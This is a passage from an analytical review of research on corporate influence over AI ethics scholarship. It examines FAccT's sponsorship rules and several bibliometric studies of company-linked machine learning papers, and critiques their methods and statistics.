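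Young and colleagues draw on medicine for evidence that such arrangements bias results in general. They cite reviews showing that company-funded drug trials tend to favour the company's drug, and two studies of medical society meetings in which every industry-sponsored contribution favoured its sponsor. Medicine has hundreds of trials to compare, but here there is only one audit. An equivalent study of FAccT would compare the conclusions of all the audits that companies paid for or helped to write with those of independent audits of similar products.

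### Studies of the conference's topics

Two larger studies of FAccT appeared at the same conference in 2022. Both read its papers in bulk, but neither recorded company ties.

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) coded the topics of 224 papers from 2018 to 2021. Fairness came up in 69% of them, and accountability and transparency in 26% each. The work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, with little discussion of regulation. Companies might well prefer that focus, but about 61% of the papers came from science and engineering, and researchers with that training may favor tools regardless of who pays them.

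Laufer and colleagues base their material on industry on a survey emailed to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. Sixty (6.5%) replied, and 42 answered the questions about the conference's faults and how to fix them. Industry influence was a major theme in the answers, though the paper does not report how many people raised it. One respondent wanted to limit the role of company researchers on the organising committee. Another hoped that FAccT could find a way for industry to contribute, since many good researchers work there. With so few replies, the survey shows that some members were worried, but not how common the worry was. Young and colleagues quote these answers in support of their case, and *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), a study of how far the conference's research depends on Western countries, repeats the concern in much the same words. On this point, all three papers appear to rely on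 the same 60 people, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues read the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 526 papers from FAccT and AIES, the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They called a paper "concrete" if it dealt with an existing application or with particular people, and "agnostic" if it did not mention any effect of algorithms on individuals or groups. At FAccT, 58% of papers were concrete and 25% agnostic, compared with 48% concrete and 50% agnostic at AIES.

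Two people coded nearly every paper, and Cohen's kappa was above 0.9 on all three of the study's measures. This very high agreement shows that the coders applied the scheme in the same way, but other researchers might reject parts of the scheme. For instance, Birhane and colleagues rated a paper on affirmative action "inadequate" because its model left out past injustice, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

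Young and colleagues treat this study as robust evidence that FAccT neglects people whom algorithms harm. Even if it is, it can't connect the neglect to companies. If a quarter of FAccT papers had a company author, an overall agnostic rate of 25% could come from quite different patterns:

| Agnostic share of company papers | Agnostic share of other papers | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25% |
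| 25% | 25% | 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 25 = 25% |
| 10% | 30% | 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 30 = 25% |

The first row would fit the theory of capture, and the last would count against it. Someone would have to add affiliations and funding to Birhane and colleagues' codes to find out which row is right. Even if the first row is right, working for companies may have led people to write agnostic papers, or companies may have hired people who already wrote them.

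### From presence to capture

FAccT publishes work that embarrasses companies, some of it by their own employees. The face recognition study that Gebru co-wrote while at Microsoft appeared at the first conference, and *Stochastic Parrots* had authors from Google. In 2022 FAccT also published Young and colleagues' attack on the conference itself, and *CounterFAccTual* (Gansky and Mcdonald, 2022), which argues that FAccT undermines its own principles. Krafft was on the steering committee by 2023, along with several other people who had pressed for stricter rules.

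This evidence rules out the crudest form of capture, in which sponsors can keep work that damages them off the programme. Young and colleagues go too far when they write that capture has "foreclosed the possibility" of a space that welcomes critical voices. Google objected to *Stochastic Parrots*, but FAccT published it and suspended Google's sponsorship.

The critical papers are much weaker evidence about work that never reached the conference. Some companies review their employees' papers before submission, and a paper that goes no further does not appear in the proceedings. *Stochastic Parrots* became widely known because the dispute ended with Gebru's departure. Other researchers could have seen this and chosen safer topics. A few well-known examples also don't establish a rate. FAccT could publish five papers a year that criticise a named company even if it would have published fifty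 without company money.

Some of what Young and colleagues say would hold no matter how many critical papers were published. In 2020 Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop near the conference for a fair where activist groups, including the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, ran tables and workshops. Young and colleagues call it the most successful example of activist perspectives at FAccT so far, but add that it helped give Google a radical image. They also draw on the theorists Stefano Harney and Fred Moten, who hold that academics who criticise the university from within help to keep it going. If both silence and criticism are signs of capture, counting critical papers can't test the idea. Abdalla and Abdalla's theory has the same problem.

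The critics also have company ties. Young had been an intern at Microsoft Research within the previous two years, and all three disclosed that they knew the founder of a competitor of Pymetrics. The rule that Abdalla and Abdalla used for professors counts internships, so a study that applied it to papers would class *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture* as company-linked because of Young's internship. Such a tie evidently does not stop someone from attacking the industry. A study that grouped internships with Pymetrics' payment for its own audit would probably miss whatever effect the payment had.

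### Sponsorship and disclosure rules in 2026

FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, as of August 2026, gives sponsors no say over papers, speakers, committees or prizes. Sponsors pay into a general fund and don't choose how the organisers spend it. A top-level sponsor pays $75,000 and gets thanks from the stage, its logo at the venue and on the website, eight free registrations and access to the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. These rules make it hard for a sponsor to influence the programme directly, but they do less to limit recruitment and don't affect what a company's own staff or grantees choose to submit.

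The executive committee approves sponsors. If at least two members of the steering committee object to a sponsor, the whole steering committee votes. To reject the sponsor, more than half of the members must take part and most of the votes cast must be against it. With the 72 members of 2023, rejection would require at least 37 voters and, if nobody left the ballot blank, at least 19 votes against. If too few people vote, the executive committee can still reject the sponsor.

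Some of FAccT's rules have loosened since 2023. The 2023 version of its *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* barred sponsors from organising parties or events alongside the conference. FAccT also required 2023 papers to include a detailed funding statement modelled on those in medical journals. Authors had to name each funder, explain its part in the design, data, analysis, writing and decision to submit, and list financial interests from the previous 36 months. By contrast, FAccT (2026) tells authors submitting to the 2027 conference that they "may" include acknowledgements and a statement of competing interests.

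| Subject | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New sponsors | Steering committee votes on all of them | Vote only after two objections |
| Sponsors' events | Banned | Rule under review; no support for recruitment or promotional events |
| Sponsors' payments | Names public, amounts not | Budget shared at a conference meeting and later on Slack |
| Funding statement in accepted papers | Required | Optional in the guide for authors |

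The 2026 guide requires only one statement, on the use of generative AI. Authors must disclose using a chatbot to correct grammar, but apparently not a grant from the company that makes the chatbot. The separate instructions for final versions may ask for more. Reviewers will not see a funding statement in either case, because authors must leave it out of the anonymous submission. Anonymity prevents reviewers from favouring a famous laboratory, but also from asking harder questions when a company has paid for an audit of its own product.

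FAccT has adopted one of Barocas and Hildebrandt's simpler recommendations, a notice that taking an organisation's money does not mean endorsing it. The 2026 policy does not include their proposals to cap any one sponsor's share of the sponsorship money at 20%, set quotas for different kinds of funder, or bar people from voting on their own employer or its competitors.

Counts of funding at FAccT will have to allow for these changes in the disclosure rules, which could make reported company grants rise around 2023 or fall after 2026 even if the companies gave the same amount throughout. Affiliations are steadier evidence than reported funding. FAccT printed authors' institutions beside their names in its 2024 list of accepted papers, so employment ties, at least, would be easy to add to a study of what the papers argue.

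## Values and topics in company-linked machine learning papers

Unlike the studies of FAccT's topics, two studies of machine learning in general recorded who had paid for papers as well as what the papers discussed. Most machine learning papers propose or test algorithms, so they discuss ethics, if at all, in a few sentences about why the work matters or what could go wrong. One team read 100 papers sentence by sentence, and the other searched almost 11,000 for a handful of words. Their conclusions appear to conflict. The first team sees the field's neglect of social harm as consistent with its growing ties to companies, while the second finds that company papers mention social issues about as often as academic ones.

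### One hundred papers read by hand

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. It used highly cited papers because citations show what the field rewards. Abeba Birhane also led the study of FAccT and AIES papers, with other co-authors.

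They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, over 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every value that a sentence "uplifted", meaning presented as desirable in research. A claim that a method learns faster than others would count towards efficiency. The team started with seven ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them, for a total of 75. They also graded how well each paper justified its work by a social need and how far it discussed possible harm.

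Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and efficiency in 84%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight did not mention any social need, and only four made a rigorous case for one. Ninety-eight did not mention possible harm, although some dealt with face-swapping or identifying people in images. One paper mentioned harm briefly and one discussed it.

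Two people coded the same 40% of the papers. They agreed on the values 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.45, probably because most values are absent from most sentences. Kappa was 0.60 for social need and 0.79 for harm. The finding that papers rarely mention harm is therefore more reliable than the exact figure for any one value.

Company ties rose steeply between the two periods:

| Share of the highly cited papers | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
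|---|---|---|
| An author works for a company | 24% | 55% |
| An author works for Big Tech | 13% | 47% |
| Any company tie, by employment or funding | 45% | 79% |
| Any Big Tech tie, by employment or funding | 21% | 66% |

"Big Tech" here means Abdalla and Abdalla's fourteen companies plus DeepMind. The first version of the paper put company authors at 71% and Big Tech authors at 58% in 2018/19. The 2022 version replaced these figures with the lower ones in the table, but the old figures still appear in a web post, *Corporate Affiliations and Funding of Machine Learning Papers* (2021).

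#### No comparison by company tie

Birhane and colleagues did not compare company-linked papers with the rest. They report the growth of company ties over time, but in their main results they combine the values for all 100 papers and leave differences between years to future work. In an appendix, they use a simple classifier to trace performance values at NeurIPS back to 1987 and find a gradual rise, which they advise readers to treat with caution. They describe the growth of company ties as "consistent with" the values they found, and leave the causal argument to others, including Abdalla and Abdalla.

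The published percentages still show that papers without a company tie share the field's main values and its main omission. If half the papers come from each period, about 62 of the 100 have a company tie, leaving 38 without one. Only four papers failed to uplift performance, so even if all four were among the 38, at least 34 of the 38 (89%) did uplift it. By the same reasoning, at least 36 of the 38 (95%) did not mention harm. Companies could still have influenced the whole field, for instance because students want to work for them, but comparing papers with and without ties would not detect an influence on both groups.

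Only two papers mention harm, too few to show a difference between papers with and without company ties. If company ties were unrelated to mentioning harm, both papers would have a tie with probability (62/100) × (61/99) = 38%, and neither would with probability (38/100) × (37/99) = 14%, so no result would be surprising. Social need is more promising, since 32 papers mention one, but with groups of 62 and 38, the shares would have to differ by about 19 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison should also be between papers from the same period, because the later papers have more company ties and may differ for other reasons. The team has published all its annotations, so anyone could make this comparison.

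Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field defines these values in ways that concentrate power. Readers can accept their counts without accepting this interpretation. Their best example is efficiency. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources, and many presented efficiency as a way to use larger models or more data, which favours whoever already has the most computers. But a method that needs less memory also helps a university group with a single machine, whether or not its inventors mention this, though none of the 100 papers offered evidence of such a benefit.

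### Keywords in 10,772 papers

Hagendorff and Meding (2020) compared company papers with academic ones in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*. They downloaded every paper from NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR (the main computer vision conference) for 2015 to 2019, and could search the text of 10,772 of them.

A script classified the papers by searching their author and institution sections for terms from two lists. One list held academic terms such as "University" and "EPFL", and the other held companies such as Google, Tencent and Siemens. The script labeled a paper academic if it matched only the first list, company if it matched only the second, and mixed if it matched both. About 10% of the papers matched neither. A paper from a university and an unlisted start-up would count as purely academic.

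The script ignored capitalization and matched parts of words, so Hagendorff and Meding put spaces around "MIT" to stop it from matching "admit". They did the same for NEC and Intel but do not mention doing so for Uber, which means a university paper by someone called Huber may have been counted as mixed. Reading the papers by hand would avoid such mistakes, though they are probably rare.

The search for ethical topics used the terms "AI safety", "fairn", "accountab", "transpar", "privacy", "anonymity", "security", "ethic" and "explainab". Most of these come from NeurIPS's subject category for social impact. The full word "anonymity" was used because "anonym" would have matched every paper that thanked its anonymous reviewers. The search also covered bibliographies, so a paper could be counted as mentioning an ethical topic because of the title of a work it cited.

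The share of papers with these terms rose by 3.2 percentage points a year. After adjusting for year and conference, the share was 3.1 percentage points lower among company papers than among academic papers (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.0). Mixed papers used the terms about as often as academic ones. Hagendorff and Meding rejected the idea of academia's ethical "superiority".

They later revised the lists of institutions. Among other changes, they moved the partly industry-funded Vector Institute from the company list to the academic one. The gap fell to 2.6 points, with an interval of −0.3 to 5.6, which includes zero. Reclassifying a few institutions was therefore enough to make a barely significant result non-significant. The figures make it unlikely that company papers mention these subjects much more or much less often than academic ones, but neither version shows that the two groups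 are equal, because company papers could still be almost six points behind.

#### Topics, citations and conflicts of interest

The groups differed more on technical subjects. The words "adversarial" and "reinforcement", which refer to techniques popular at the time, were 11.5 points more common in company papers. Hagendorff and Meding estimate that academia was about two years behind, but they chose the words knowing that the techniques had become popular. The lag could mean that companies set the agenda and universities follow, or companies may have hired people who already worked on these techniques.

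Company papers also attracted more citations. Hagendorff and Meding estimate the difference at 0.985 in a model that predicts the logarithm of expected citations. A company paper's expected citations are therefore e^0.985, or about 2.7, times those of an academic paper from the same year and conference, although Hagendorff and Meding write that the estimate has no direct interpretation. For a mixed paper, the ratio is about 1.7. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues also report an advantage for company-funded papers. Hagendorff and Meding note that companies may recruit researchers who are already successful, which would produce the gap even if working for a company did not increase citations.

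Birhane and colleagues sampled the most cited papers, so their study includes a larger share of company papers than the field does. In 2019, about a third of all NeurIPS and ICML papers had a company author, compared with 55% of the later group of papers in their study.

Hagendorff and Meding found that 15% to 20% of purely academic papers named a company in their acknowledgements, but only three papers in the whole collection had an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. They conclude that conflicts exist and authors do not clearly state them. That is a little harsh, since thanking a funder by name already discloses the funding, and some of these authors may only have been thanking a company for equipment or an employee for comments. NeurIPS did not require a statement on financial conflicts until 2020, after the period the study covered.

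### What the two methods can detect

The keyword search looks for "fairn", so it would count a paper that says "For fairness, we gave every method the same training time" as one that mentions social impact. Someone coding by hand would see that the sentence is about a fair experiment, not about how an algorithm treats people. In a vision paper, "transpar" could likewise refer to glass.

Keyword searches also miss values expressed in other words. One sentence in the hand-coded sample describes a technique as "among the most trusted defenses" against attacks on a model. The coders marked the sentence as valuing security, although it does not use that word.

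Both kinds of error tend to hide differences between groups. Let *p* be the share of papers that really discuss social impact, *s* the fraction of those that the search finds, and *f* the fraction of the other papers that it picks up by mistake. The search then reports a share of

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*.

Suppose a keyword search finds a share *s* of the papers that address a topic and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that don't. If both rates are the same for company and academic papers, the reported gap between the two groups is (*s* − *f*) times the true gap. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3, a true gap of six points would be reported as three. Hagendorff and Meding report neither rate, so the small gap they found could reflect a small true difference or a larger one that keyword errors reduced. If the error rates differ between the groups, the reported gap could even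 be in the wrong direction.

Word choice also matters, because companies and academics may use different words for similar concerns. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, found that the company's texts for a wide audience mostly discuss safety and seldom discuss ethics. Thirty-one of OpenAI's research publications did use the language of ethics, and two of the three that used it most densely had outside co-authors. Hagendorff and Meding's list would match any use of "ethic" but would match safety only in the exact phrase "AI safety", so a company paper about safe behaviour in robots could easily go uncounted.

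The keyword search measures averages more precisely than the hand-coding does. Its margin of error was about three points either way, whereas the 100 hand-coded papers could reveal only differences of about 19 points or more. Detecting a small difference in how often papers raise a subject therefore requires the large sample. People still have to read the papers to compare what they say about the subject, because the word "privacy" appears both in a paper that accuses a company of violating it and in one that complains about privacy law.

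Yamauchi and Katsurai also ran a document classifier on the AAAI and IJCAI papers they studied, to see whether joint university–company papers differed in content from the rest. They found no significant difference. But general comparisons of text like this one mostly reflect technical subject matter, so a sentence or two about harm would hardly affect the result.

#### Automating the hand coding

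Birhane and colleagues tried to extend hand coding to the scale of a keyword search by training simple classifiers on their own annotations. They scored the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the labels a classifier applies that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds). A perfect classifier scores 1. Most values scored about 0.5 or less, and some scored 0. Performance, one of the values, scored over 0.75 because authors express it with a few obvious words such as "accuracy". A study that relied on these classifiers would have found many references to performance but missed the subtler values.

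*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter list of ten values, one of which combines fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. Two of the researchers labelled 1,032 sentences, and the team then built word lists to detect the values, which scored between 0.71 and 0.88. The word lists beat prompted language models on at least five of the ten values, though newer models might do better. The team applied the lists to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 and compared 32 subfields, but left the question of whether values vary with funding to future work. If someone added funding data, the comparison missing from the 100-paper study could be made across these abstracts.

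### The impact statements of 2020

Papers can omit harms simply because nobody asks about them. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences. The statement did not count towards the page limit. A year later the conference replaced it with a checklist.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements and sorted them by affiliation. Of the papers, 1,163 came from academia alone, 122 from companies alone and 613 from both. Authors could say that the requirement did not apply to them, and 185 papers (10%) effectively opted out. To identify these, the team read the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer, assuming that anything longer was a real attempt. The 185 include 45 ambiguous cases that the team decided on balance to count as opt-outs.

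The opt-out rate was 11% for academic papers, 9% for mixed papers and 7% for company papers. If anything, company authors were the most willing to write something. But only eight company papers opted out, and with so few the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

Opt-out rates differed far more by subject matter than by affiliation. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications, and this difference alone could explain the gap between companies and academia. In a hypothetical example, 25% of theoretical papers and 5% of all others opt out, regardless of affiliation. If 30% of academic papers and 10% of company papers are theoretical, the overall rates are 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 5% = 11% for academia and 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 5% = 7% for companies. These match the observed rates without any effect of affiliation.

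Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common themes, and Ashurst and colleagues found them fairly consistent across the three groups. They also counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" to see whether authors favored good outcomes over bad ones. The average statement had 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". They call this method crude. It misses, for example, the implied benefit when an author lists a medical application without calling it beneficial. They report the counts only for all statements combined, so the counts cannot show whether company authors were more positive.

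The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors worked mainly on that analysis. A company can evidently write at length about the dangers of its own product, but the statement's length does not show whether OpenAI left out anything more damaging.

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements by hand. Some authors left out negative consequences or declared that there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. Coding statements this way comes closer to measuring candour than the opt-out rate does, since a statement can be long and entirely favourable. Nobody seems to have combined this coding with the affiliations that Ashurst and colleagues collected,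 although both groups worked on the same statements.

Even so, the impact statement requirement seems to have mattered more than who employed the authors. Almost none of the highly cited papers from 2018 and 2019 mentioned harm, yet in 2020 about 90% of NeurIPS papers offered some account of their impact, and 80% of the statements contained a synonym of "negative". The samples and methods differ, but this change is much larger than the four-point gap between academic and company papers. This is one more reason to compare papers from the same venue and year, since the effect of a conference's rules could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of company money.

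### Language models and critical stance

*What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of the limitations authors admit in their own work. It covers the "Limitations" sections of 16,067 papers from ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language technology, for 2020 to 2025. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted each section's content into categories such as too little data or too narrow a scope. The model could also propose new categories for content that didn't fit the existing ones, and people then accepted or rejected them.

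To check the model, two or three members of the team labelled 150 sections themselves and settled their disagreements by discussion. Measured against these labels, about one in six of the model's labels was wrong (precision 0.827), and it missed nearly one in five of those it should have applied (recall 0.811). Its F1 score was 0.801. Before discussion, the human coders' agreement was 0.644 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Adding the model as another coder left alpha almost unchanged at 0.647, so the model's labels differed from the coders' about as much as the coders' labels differed from one another.

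They then compared papers written only by people at large companies with papers that had no large-company author. Of the company papers, 56.6% mentioned a limited scope, compared with 63.6% of the others. This was the only clear difference between the two groups, and it remained significant after a correction for testing many categories at once. Company papers were also less likely to mention scarce data, but that gap could have been due to chance.

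Company authors may be less candid about their papers' limitations, or their papers may have fewer limitations to report. The fastest-growing admission about scope was that the authors had tested only models of a certain size, and a company with plenty of computing power can more easily test large ones. The comparison also did not adjust for research area or year, although admissions of limited scope rose from about 30% of sections in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. It defined large companies using the 2025 Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of publicly traded companies, which would have left OpenAI and Anthropic, both then private, in the comparison group.

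Three of the six authors work at Google Research, so *What Limits Us?* would itself be a company-linked paper under most of the definitions in use. This does not make the result suspect, particularly as it is mildly unflattering to companies.

#### From limitations to criticism

Admitting a limitation is different from criticizing a company, because authors can list every weakness in their experiment without asking whether anyone should build the product. No published study appears to have used a language model to classify AI ethics papers by how critical they are of companies and then compared papers with and without company ties, although some of the tools for this exist.

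Researchers can study what authors write around an awkward statement. Thaeprasit and colleagues examined the remarks that directly followed an admitted limitation and were not themselves limitations. Of these, 40% promised future work, compared with the 33% expected if the remarks came in random order, a pattern they call a "soft landing". Researchers could check whether authors soften criticism of a company in a similar way, and whether they do so more often when the company has funded the work.

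Another approach is to separate how a paper is written from what it reports. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) does this for papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Language models generate alternative versions of the writing and judge texts in pairs, and the researchers checked these judgements against those of paid human annotators. The same approach could help compare audits. Two auditors might find the same error rate in a product, but one might call it acceptable while the other calls it a reason to withdraw the product. Comparing the audits by topic or keyword would miss this difference.

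Error rates that seem acceptable when a model detects mentions of limitations could be a serious problem when it detects criticism of companies, because criticism is probably much rarer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers criticise a company, and a model finds 81 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. It would flag 126 papers, of which 45, more than a third, would not be critical. People could read the flagged papers and remove the mistakes. To find the 19 critical papers that the model missed, they would also have to read some of the 874 it did not flag, without knowing which papers had company money.

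## How much responsible AI research companies publish

Comparing company papers with academic ones leaves out companies that publish nothing on the subject. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) counted how many AI firms publish responsible AI research, a broader category than AI ethics that also includes privacy, transparency and some safety work. They posted the study in May 2024 and revised it in January 2026, mostly to soften the wording. The data cover 2010 to 2022, so they describe how companies published before ChatGPT.

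The study defines an AI firm as a company with at least one US patent in AI, which gave 1,771 firms. Ahmed and colleagues downloaded all 679,919 peer-reviewed papers in Scopus by these firms' staff, on every subject. For comparison, they took 5,265,419 papers from 100 leading computer science universities. The sample excludes preprints and any company without a US AI patent, however much it publishes.

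### Identifying the papers

Nobody could read six million papers, so the team trained a classifier. Its examples of responsible AI were 930 papers from FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a smaller conference on equity and access in algorithms. Another 6,425 papers, from mainstream AI conferences and from journals, served as counterexamples. One model scored each paper's abstract and another scored its title together with the name of the journal or conference. A paper counted as responsible AI if

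0.7 × abstract score + 0.3 × title and venue score > 0.5.

The venue can therefore determine whether a paper counts. Suppose an abstract scores 0.6. If the paper appeared at FAccT and scored 0.9 on the second model, its total would be 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69, and it would count. If the same paper appeared at NeurIPS and scored 0.2, its total would be 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48, and it wouldn't. Company researchers are more common at the mainstream conferences, so this rule may undercount them.

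The team checked 500 classified papers by hand and found 38 errors, an accuracy of 92.4%. This is weak evidence that the classifier works well, because responsible AI papers are rare. If they make up about one AI paper in forty, a random 500 would contain only about a dozen, and a classifier that rejected every paper would be over 97% accurate. Stronger evidence for the gap between companies and universities is that it also appeared when the team used a list of more than 170 keywords suggested by experts, and again when a language model sorted the papers. The keyword search did not use the venue, so the venue rule can't explain the whole gap.

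The classifier was trained on ethics conference papers, so it is a poor guide to AI safety research by the leading laboratories. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examines which topics those laboratories choose to study.

### How many firms publish any

The 2024 version of the study by Ahmed and colleagues led with the claim that nearly 90% of AI firms with patents "conduct no research into responsible AI". The data show only that these firms published no such research, and 1,252 of the 1,771 firms had published no AI research of any kind. The revised version starts from the other 519, of which 34.5% had at least one responsible AI paper. Both percentages imply that about 179 firms had published responsible AI research. About 58 of them had published five or more such papers in thirteen years.

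Even the 34.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how much each firm publishes. If one AI paper in forty concerns responsible AI, a firm that neither favors nor avoids the subject has a probability of 1 − 0.975^*n* of writing at least one such paper among *n* AI papers. That probability is 2.5% for one paper, 22% for ten, about 35% for 17 and 92% for a hundred. Many of the 519 firms may publish too little for the absence of a responsible AI paper to be informative.

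The comparison of the 100 firms that publish most on AI with the 100 universities avoids this problem. The two groups published similar amounts of conventional AI research, but the firms published fewer responsible AI papers. The gap was about the same when each paper was weighted by its citations divided by one more than its age in years. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, publishing responsible AI papers at rates like those of elite universities.

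Universities also have law, philosophy and sociology departments that can add responsible AI papers without adding any conventional ones, whereas few companies employ many philosophers. Comparing companies with computer science departments alone would show whether company computer scientists neglect the subject more than academic ones do. The gap would probably be smaller.

Counts of company ties in AI ethics usually lack a baseline, but conference papers provide one. Between 2018 and 2022, about a fifth of the papers at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO had a company author, and the share hardly changed. At ten leading conventional AI conferences, the share rose from 29% to 37% over the same years. By this measure, companies were less prominent in AI ethics than in AI as a whole, and the gap was growing. These figures count only employment, so including grants could change the comparison.

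Company authors had influence well out of proportion to their number. Half of the 50 most cited papers from the three ethics conferences had at least one company author, and six had only company authors. According to the 2024 version, nine of those 25 papers had authors who had since lost or left their jobs.

### The range of topics

Ahmed and colleagues compared the topics of 10,799 abstracts that the classifier had labelled responsible AI. University authors alone wrote 10,408 of them, and company authors alone wrote 391; the team left out joint papers. A program sorted the abstracts by vocabulary into ten groups, and the team compared how each side's papers were distributed. Company papers were concentrated in explainable AI, algorithmic fairness and how people interact with AI systems. University papers focused more on moral questions and what the study calls "equitable AI". Both sides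 wrote about privacy. Other methods, including a count of terms for subjects such as human rights and environmental harm, produced a similar division between technical and social subjects.

The group labels may be inaccurate. The most characteristic words in the "equitable AI" group include poverty, inequality, income, wealth and households, but neither "AI" nor "algorithm". A group from a second method, labelled "accountability", features police, race, crime and disparities. The lists emphasise words that distinguish one group from the others, so AI terms could be common in these papers without appearing in the lists. But some of the abstracts may well be ordinary social science about poverty or policing that the classifier mistook for AI research. Universities publish a lot of that work and companies publish hardly any, so such mistakes would make universities look more productive and more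 concerned with society than they are. Reading 50 abstracts from each group would show whether the classifier made this mistake.

The study is also inconsistent about whether company research is becoming narrower. According to the main text, it has concentrated on fewer themes over time, but the appendix reports that companies covered four of ten topics at the ethics conferences in 2018 and seven by 2022. Universities increased their coverage from eight topics to all ten over the same period.

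Counting topics in this way makes a group look narrower if it publishes fewer papers. If *n* papers fall at random into ten equally popular topics, they will cover 10 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) topics on average, which is 4.1 for five papers and 7.2 for twelve. Of the 851 papers at these conferences over the five years, 802 had a university author and 160 had a company author, so at least 111 had both and at most 49 came from companies alone, or about ten a year. If the appendix left out joint papers, as the main analysis did, companies could have covered four topics and then seven even if their interests were as broad as those of academics.

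### Patent citations as evidence of use

Ahmed and colleagues also used patent citations to study whether responsible AI findings reach products. Patents cite earlier work relevant to the invention, so a firm that builds on a paper may cite it when applying for a patent. In the study's example, an IBM patent for detecting unintended bias in chatbots cites an AIES paper on ethical problems in dialogue systems. The team matched its papers against 32.7 million citations from US patents to scientific publications and against a separate set of 141,770 AI patents.

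| Papers cited by patents | Responsible AI | Conventional AI | Responsible per 100 conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company papers, all patents | 88 | 7,532 | 1.2 |
| University papers, all patents | 396 | 15,236 | 2.6 |
| Company papers, AI patents | 3 | 1,438 | 0.2 |
| University papers, AI patents | 17 | 1,949 | 0.9 |

The gap between 396 and 15,236 may reflect how few responsible AI papers there are to cite. The study does not report the share of each kind of paper that patents cite, which would allow a fair comparison. It does assume, as a benchmark for output, 2.5 responsible AI papers for every 100 conventional ones. If universities published at that rate and patents were equally likely to cite a paper of either kind, 381 responsible AI papers would have patent citations, slightly fewer than the 396 found. The team admits to a small overcount. On these numbers, university research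 on responsible AI may be no less useful to inventors than other university AI research.

The ratios for AI patents are much lower, but the patent data ends in 2018, the year FAccT began, so the patents predate most responsible AI research.

A missing patent citation would be weak evidence of neglect even with better dates, because companies can use many findings without inventing anything. A company might read a paper on biased data and collect better data, change a threshold, or cancel the product, and none of these would lead to a patent. Suppose that companies use 500 of 1,000 findings, and that patents cite 10 of those 500 and none of the rest. Of the 990 uncited findings, 490 (49.5%) are in use, so learning that no patent cites a finding lowers the chance that companies use it only from 50% to 49.5%. If patents cited half of the used findings, the chance would fall to 33%, and a missing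 citation would be more informative. Nobody knows what share of the responsible AI findings in use are cited in patents, though it is presumably low.

Citations can also overstate how much research companies use in their products. Firms patent many inventions that they never sell, so IBM's patent does not show that any IBM chatbot checks itself for bias.

Ahmed and colleagues accept much of this in their revised version and list other ways research reaches products. IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness. Salesforce set up an ethics office in 2018, and SAP obtained an international certification for its AI governance. These examples show that patents miss some activity, but much of the information about it comes from the companies themselves.

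### Work that the databases miss

One innocent explanation for a firm's low output in Scopus is that it does responsible AI research but keeps it private. An engineer who tests a hiring model for bias and fixes it has done responsible AI work, but has little reason to spend months on a conference paper. If this is common, the study underestimates companies' effort. Outsiders still can't check unpublished work, which is one reason Ahmed and colleagues give for counting only peer-reviewed papers.

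Companies also publish research outside the venues that Scopus indexes. AI developers now release much of their safety testing in system cards or model cards, which describe how they built and tested a model, and Scopus does not index these. Anthropic published its 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method for training a model with written principles, as a preprint. Companies choose when to release their own documents, and some have come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published a six-page one three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reported that OpenAI's card for its Deep Research product came weeks late. Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. Including such documents in a count would raise company output, but a six-page card is not equivalent to a reviewed paper.

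Public commitments are an even less direct measure of research. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) collected the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 firms and linked them to job advertisements, papers and patents. They argue that firms adopt principles partly because AI scientists want to work for employers that have them. If so, a count of principles partly measures competition for staff.

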